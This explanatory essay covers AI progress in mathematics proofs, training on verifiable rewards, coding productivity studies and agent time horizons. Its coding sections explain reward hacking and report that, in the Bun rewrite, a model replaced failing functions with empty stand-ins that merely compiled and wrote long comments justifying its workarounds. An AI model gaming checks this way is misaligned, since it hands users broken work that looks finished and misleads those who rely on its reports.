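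Many firms now write their practices down as "skills", sets of instructions that a model opens when a task needs them. This works to the extent that employees can describe what they do, and somebody has to maintain the resulting library. One Useful Thing mentions one large company with thousands of skills and another where a council that meets a few times a quarter must approve each one. In one line of research, models struggled to find the right skill when a few helpful ones were mixed in with many useless ones.

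### Discoveries from connecting fields

In 1988 the information scientist Don Swanson compared medical papers on migraine with papers on magnesium, two literatures that rarely cited each other. He found eleven indirect links suggesting that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. A system that has learned both literatures, and thousands of others, should be able to find such links routinely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked since 2023 why language models haven't made discoveries of this kind if they know so much.

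One possible answer is that a model can store two facts without recalling them together. Pre-training strengthens links that appear in text, which excludes links nobody has made yet. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, found that models are also uneven at producing ideas. They asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many different ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Combinations of models did better than any single one. The test mostly measures quantity, though. Another model judged the ideas, an idea needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 to count, and nobody tested any of them in a laboratory.

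Mathematics offers a better test, because other people can check a finished proof. An early hint came when the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem unaided. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the solution replaced the usual techniques with ones from a different area of algebraic geometry, though peer review was still pending. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem in geometry. It followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers million-dollar prizes.

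On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about three hours' worth of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed full solutions to roughly 6% of those attempted. Solving that many problems would be an astonishing career for a human mathematician. But OpenAI didn't publish which problems the model failed on, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of mathematics it is bad at.

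Some of these proofs do connect distant subjects. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick, and two papers built on it, in the solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as problems can be. The best-known result in the release concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on this proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, which is the kind of discovery needed to answer the objection.

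Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Some come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the problems have a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 out of 372, or 34%. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, which may explain the difference. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The withdrawn proofs came from a group without Lean versions, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

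A valid Lean proof can still prove something other than what the paper claims. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in the release matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

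OpenAI also claimed that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters to treat this claim as unverified until other people can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The Riemann Hypothesis is the stronger claim that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The October result allowed an error of roughly 10¹⁴ in the predicted number of primes below 10¹⁶, and the full hypothesis reduces that to roughly 10⁸. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA had said that proving the hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November 2026, Levent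 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The communities count Lean's official kernel among these checkers, but Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernel had not finished checking the full exported proof by the morning of 22 November. By then, Lean's own checker had accepted every module separately, and no checker had rejected anything. An error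 now seems very unlikely.

Formal acceptance of the proof will take longer. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, and that its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

It is harder to judge whether the proof makes the sort of connection Tao had in mind. Alpöge's four-page note starts from Stepanov's method, an existing proof of a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the method with a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from another part of number theory. According to unwire.hk, Michael Rubinstein,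 a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has released a draft explaining the proof's methods to colleagues. But Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier writes that nobody can yet explain it from end to end. Alpöge is also an exceptional number theorist, so we can't tell from the proof what Claude would have done with an ordinary user.

The objection no longer holds for mathematics, but breadth alone can't explain why, since GPT-4 already had broad knowledge in 2023 and produced nothing comparable. The more likely cause is that newer models can reason for hours and try many combinations of what they know, a skill that developers train on problems with checkable answers. In medicine, checking a proposed link like Swanson's takes a clinical trial, so there is much less reason to expect hundreds of confirmed discoveries in a day.

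## Speed on well-specified coding problems

Coding is the clearest example of a skill in which AI systems can work much faster than people, because programmers can check code automatically with tests. Tests are small programs that run the main program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. AI developers use them to train models to write code and to measure how well the models do it, and users rely on them to check the finished work. However, it is easy to overestimate how much of a programmer's job AI speeds up.

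### How a test becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works in a loop. The model receives a problem, such as a function to write, and produces several different solutions, which it can do because it picks each word partly at random. Software runs every solution against the tests and gives it a reward r, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make each solution more or less probable. In a simple version, the size of the push is proportional to:

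r − r̄

Here r̄ is the average reward of all solutions to that problem. If two of eight solutions pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each pass gets a push of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to produce passing code, such as handling empty inputs or rereading an error message before changing anything, become more common. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy or explain why the good ones work.

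If all eight solutions fail or all eight pass, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem will produce both passes and failures in about 90% of batches of eight. With a 0.1% chance, that falls to less than 1%. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the current model can solve some of the time.

### Which tasks a model can practise

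Andrej Karpathy, who popularised the term "jagged intelligence", thinks this loop explains much of the jaggedness. Older software automated tasks that a programmer could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. In *Verifiability*, he argues that neural networks automate tasks whose results a machine can verify, because a network can practise those. He says the model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one.

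The time needed to check each attempt matters a great deal. Suppose a developer wants a million attempts at a task. If a test takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can check all the attempts in under three hours. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each attempt, the checking takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. A bug fix can be checked quickly if there is a known test for it, but a persuasive business plan needs an expert's judgement. Reorganising a company meets none of the three conditions, since nobody can put the company back as it was and try again.

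The argument fits the rapid progress in mathematics and code, but it doesn't establish how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. Karpathy hopes they will generalise, "fingers crossed". Some evidence suggests that they carry over quite well within programming. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks its staff attempt rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged success, and Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can affect the figures. AI may still improve at work that is hard to check, though perhaps later than at work that is easy to check.

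### Passing the test without doing the task

The software in the training loop checks only whether the code passes the tests, and code can pass without doing what the user wanted. Suppose the tests for a function that recognises prime numbers cover only 7, 9 and 13. A model could write a function that answers "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else. It would get 11 wrong but pass all three tests and earn the same reward as a correct function. Training would then make this kind of trick, which researchers call reward hacking, more common.

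Developers can make tests harder to cheat by hiding them from the model, or by trying thousands of random numbers instead of three. But tests still cover only what somebody thought to test. Few check whether the next programmer can understand the code, for example, so a model usually gets no reward for making it readable.

Errors in tests also distort the scores that developers advertise. In SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, a model receives a real open-source program and bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Anthropic notes that models went from scoring in the low single digits to saturating the benchmark in two years. The most quoted version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems that human reviewers screened for fairness.

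In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, a test might require a function to have a particular name that isn't in the bug report.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This compounds the problem of faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the project's original fix will use the expected function name and pass, while a model that solves the problem from scratch may fail. A score well above 84% could therefore reflect memorization or lucky guessing as much as skill. Small differences between models are even weaker evidence of skill, since a four-point lead is only 20 problems, all of which could be among the 82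 with faulty tests.

OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI labelled it "Flawed" in September. SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has longer tasks and more detailed descriptions of what the code must do. It also scores models by running tests, so a faulty test can still reject good code or accept bad code. The 16% applies only to Verified, and anyone relying on a Pro score would need an audit of Pro's tests.

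### Where the speed comes from

An AI system can finish a coding job quickly for three reasons. The first is that it can write a page of code in seconds, faster than a person can type. This speed helps most when the programmer already knows exactly what to ask for.

A company can also run many copies of the model at once. Sixty copies might do two months' work in a day, but only if the work divides into independent parts, such as translating sixty files. Finding the cause of a single bug usually can't be split up this way, because each clue determines where to look next.

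Finally, failed attempts are cheap. If one attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts help less than this because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Without a test, someone has to read all ten, or pick one and accept a 30% chance that it works.

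Retrying makes a weak test more dangerous. Suppose that on a hard problem 1% of attempts are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass the test. If a user retries until an attempt passes, that attempt will be wrong two times out of three.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A project from May 2026 drew on all three sources of speed. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that makes programmers manage memory by hand. Small memory-management mistakes kept making Bun crash or waste memory. The Rust language prevents many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

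Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes completing the rewrite in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He built about 50 workflows, loops that hand out tasks to copies of the model. In a typical loop, one copy wrote some code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies received only the code, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Up to 64 copies ran at a time, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

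At its fastest, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If all 64 copies were running, this was only about 20 lines a minute each, so most of the speed came from the number of copies. Writing the code also took only a small part of the schedule. Work began on 3 May, and the copies had translated the code by the early hours of 6 May, but about 16,000 errors stopped it from running. The copies spent most of the remaining eight days on easily repeated attempts to fix these errors and then the failing tests. When Sumner first ran the full set of tests, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23.

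This was possible because the old program and its tests were a nearly complete specification. A programmer starting a new product has to decide what it should do in thousands of situations, and the old code already contained almost all of those decisions. The tests made more than a million separate checks. They were written in TypeScript and ran Bun from the outside, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Rust's compiler, which turns Rust code into a program a computer can run, provided another check and a list of errors to fix.

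The specification still had gaps. After the merge, users and developers found 19 new bugs, all since fixed. In one, the model left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests passed, but some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The model also took a shortcut much like reward hacking. Its task in Sumner's workflow was to get all the parts of the program to compile, and it began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This behaviour is what one would expect from a model that had been rewarded for passing checks, though the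 episode doesn't prove that training caused it.

The engineer also did substantial work. Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. Early on, some copies of Claude were undoing one another's unsaved work, so he had to ban the commands that caused this. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

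Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source. His estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is also a guess. But the result is public and in use. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, evidence that the new Bun runs on very many computers. Bun may not be an isolated case. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages in a month, with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, though this doesn't show that every attempt went as well.

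### Making training code run faster

Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

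The 52 measures how fast the improved code runs, not how fast Claude works, and it doesn't mean Claude is 13 times better than the researcher. Anthropic warns against giving the number much weight, because it depends on how much waste the original code contained. Real training code has already had the obvious waste removed, so we shouldn't expect the same improvement there. We also don't know what a person would achieve with a week instead of a day.

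The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The company is reporting on its own products, but the figures fit the verifiability argument well. This task is among the easiest to check, because success is measured by how fast the program runs, and testing an attempt takes little more than running it again.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

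Most programming starts from something vaguer than an old program with a million checks. METR, a research organisation that also measures how long a task AI systems can complete, studied such work in a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The result is the percentage change in time:

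S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer.

The trial's tasks were mostly bug reports and feature requests, some with only a brief description. The projects also had high standards for new code, and changes had to satisfy a human reviewer as well as pass the tests. This looser specification may have contributed to the slowdown, but the trial can't establish that because every task was of this kind. The developers also knew their code unusually well, which made it hard for AI to speed them up, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models. The most lasting finding is probably that the developers misjudged their own speed even after doing the work, which suggests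 that programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them may be unreliable.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers and by 4% for the new recruits. The plausible range for each estimate includes zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Other developers refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks and people that AI helped most. In addition, some participants worked on something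 else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. The results are decent evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 had ended or shrunk, but they don't reliably show how large the gain has become.

### Counting what developers produce

Studies of developers' ordinary output avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they don't randomly assign who uses it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging means accepting it. The average number of pull requests submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April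 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Part of this rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with their coworkers' output in the same months, and put the increase linked to AI at 1.46 times. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% to 18%. The statistical evidence for both was weak, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

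Developers don't seem to have gamed this target by splitting each pull request in two to double their count, which would be the human version of reward hacking. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, even though the load on each reviewer doubled. None of these checks measures how valuable the extra code was.

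The gain was also much larger in newer projects. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, compared with an estimated 12% in older ones. The 12% rise is too small to distinguish from no effect, but the difference between newer and older projects is statistically significant. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's first trial, which used large, mature projects. The older projects also used different technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

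In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

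| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Depending on the measure, a headline could report a seventeenfold increase or a 30% increase from the same tools. Lines of code are the worst measure, because a model can easily write long code where short code would do. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

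Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates imply that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, the formula would be:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code coming in, H is the human effort of reviewing and preparing it, and Y is the stage's output. All three start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by only 21%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, Y would rise by only 26%. To raise output further, the company would have to add human effort or reduce how much the stage needs.

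Releases may understate the benefit, since a release can contain more improvements than it used to. The study also isn't randomised and can't measure software quality directly. But Demirer and colleagues looked for any missed benefit in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and didn't find it. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

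## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent can be very good at every small step of a job and still fail the job, because a longer job gives it more chances to make a mistake. The Bun rewrite took an enormous number of steps, but the tests caught most of the mistakes. Without such tests, one early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it.

### How small errors compound

Take a job with n steps, all of which have to be right. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent of one another, and it never repairs a mistake, then:

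chance of getting the whole job right = pⁿ

Turning the formula around gives the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to some level s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting 100 steps right | Steps at which success drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,931 |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps can do jobs ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a single-step test. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to be levelling off when the length of job a model can finish is still growing quickly.

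### A half-life for agents

Real jobs don't come divided into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gets around this by measuring a job's length in the time a person would need for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The chance of success then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount h, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

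chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the same thing as the 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set the formula equal to 0.8, which gives:

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32h

An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equally long tasks has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three in a row. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a third of its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of five hours would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less.

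The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

Ord tested whether a constant hazard, meaning an equal chance of failure in each minute of a task, fits data from early 2025. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which is close for such noisy data.

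### How to measure a time horizon

Those data came from METR, which introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The task suite it used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and an automatic scorer.

To measure a task's length, METR first times people doing it, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The people know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one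 that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

The agent then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number a reflects the agent's ability, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the task length doubles, the odds fall by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are 1 to 1, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4 to 1.

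A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for new models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack a valid human time. It also found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

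### Testing the half-life on Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes, less than a third of that.

Some of the gap could be noise. The plausible range for the 50% horizon ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, and a half-life of 110 minutes would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about the speed of progress, noticed that recent models' 50% horizons had jumped while their 80% horizons had stayed closer to the old trend. One suggested that the 50% figures were too high by chance.

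Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because other models' results differ from the constant-hazard prediction in the same direction. In the original paper by Kwa and colleagues, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

A better explanation is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole task suite. If length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

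A hypothetical example shows that such a mixture can produce Claude Opus 4.5's results. Suppose 40% of the tasks at every length are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The agent would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, which matches both measured horizons even though the hazard is constant within each task. At 289 minutes, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes are on easy ones.

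This mixture also limits what a user can gain by retrying. If the agent can never do a third of the two-hour tasks, no number of attempts will raise its success rate at that length above 67%.

### Does the risk fall as the agent goes on?

Ord has since dropped the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, accepts a new analysis that uses a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

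chance of success on a task of length t = e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. k is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% success would be 44 minutes, which is closer to the actual 27 minutes but still too high. Ord is puzzled by the gap.

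A falling hazard may mean that an agent which has got through the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next one, which would be good news. It can also come from combining easy and hard tasks, as in the invented mixture, even though the risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success curve of the usual shape can't distinguish between these explanations, however accurately anyone measures it. The curve is even compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

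Running an agent twice on the same task can help show whether its hazard, the risk of failing at each point in the work, is constant or falls during the task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in both runs of a task of length t should be as likely as succeeding once at length 2t, because the agent has to get through the same amount of work without failing. This also holds across a mix of easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix is the same at both lengths. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes at length t should be less likely than one at 2t, because the agent has to get through the risky beginning twice.

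Applying this test to METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. When the comparison used runs launched at different times, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data and three of five in the newer data. That signal isn't very secure, because it disappeared for all ten models when the analysis used only tasks on which people had been timed. Even a genuine signal might mean only that longer tasks are harder per minute. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. Still, its negative point holds up well against a simple example, and the shape of a horizon curve is not enough to conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a long job goes on.

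The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. There is no good general estimate of how long a task an agent can handle when one failure in a hundred is too many.

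### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula pⁿ treats every error as fatal. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to:

(1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step and repairs nine in ten of its errors gets through 100 steps 90.5% of the time, the same as an agent that is 99.9% accurate and repairs nothing. This assumes that repairs don't introduce new errors, which is optimistic because bug fixes sometimes do.

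In the data that Ord examined, people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would leave them with a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently from halving the rate at every doubling of length instead of every 1.5 hours.) Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. One explanation is that people catch and fix their earlier mistakes. Another is that the group included stronger and weaker programmers, and the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks. Mixing easy and hard tasks creates the same problem.

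Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, favour the first explanation. They find that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, against 0.04 for people. This means that a person with the same 50% horizon as a model would do better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold while the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models have improved by making fewer errors per step, and that they still lack much of people's ability to monitor their own work and change course.

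In one example, leading models of late 2025 were asked to build a small web application for practising chess endgames, with three positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and the draggable pieces, but most often included illegal positions. Claude Code had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but didn't use it. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would probably have tried out the endgames.

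The example illustrates missing self-monitoring, but it is a single task on models that newer ones have replaced, and the ratios can't separate poor recovery from uneven task difficulty. Transcripts of agents at work are more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had just failed. Agents still had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information. An agent can hardly fix a mistake it hasn't detected, which is another reason good tests help so much in coding.

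### Errors that lead to more errors

Some models also get worse as their own mistakes pile up. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy must have been falling.

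To find out why, the researchers changed the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models had become less accurate by then even when the record contained no errors, evidently because the conversation was long. Larger models mostly didn't have that problem. But the more errors the researchers put into the record, the more often models of all sizes got turn 100 wrong. This is probably because pre-training teaches a network to continue text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a record full of wrong answers.

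Reasoning before each answer largely fixed this. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to their old answers. Deleting the earlier record helped the models that didn't reason.

The leading models of 2026 normally reason before they answer, so they probably no longer have the simplest form of this weakness. That is an inference from 2025 models doing sums, and errors in real jobs are harder to recover from. When an agent writes a bug into a file, the bug stays there however carefully the agent thinks about its next step. Agents can also forget earlier decisions when a job outgrows the context window, which is a separate problem.

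Reasoning also lets a model do more in a single turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. When models could reason, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple compounding formula, these results correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini.

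### The latest horizons

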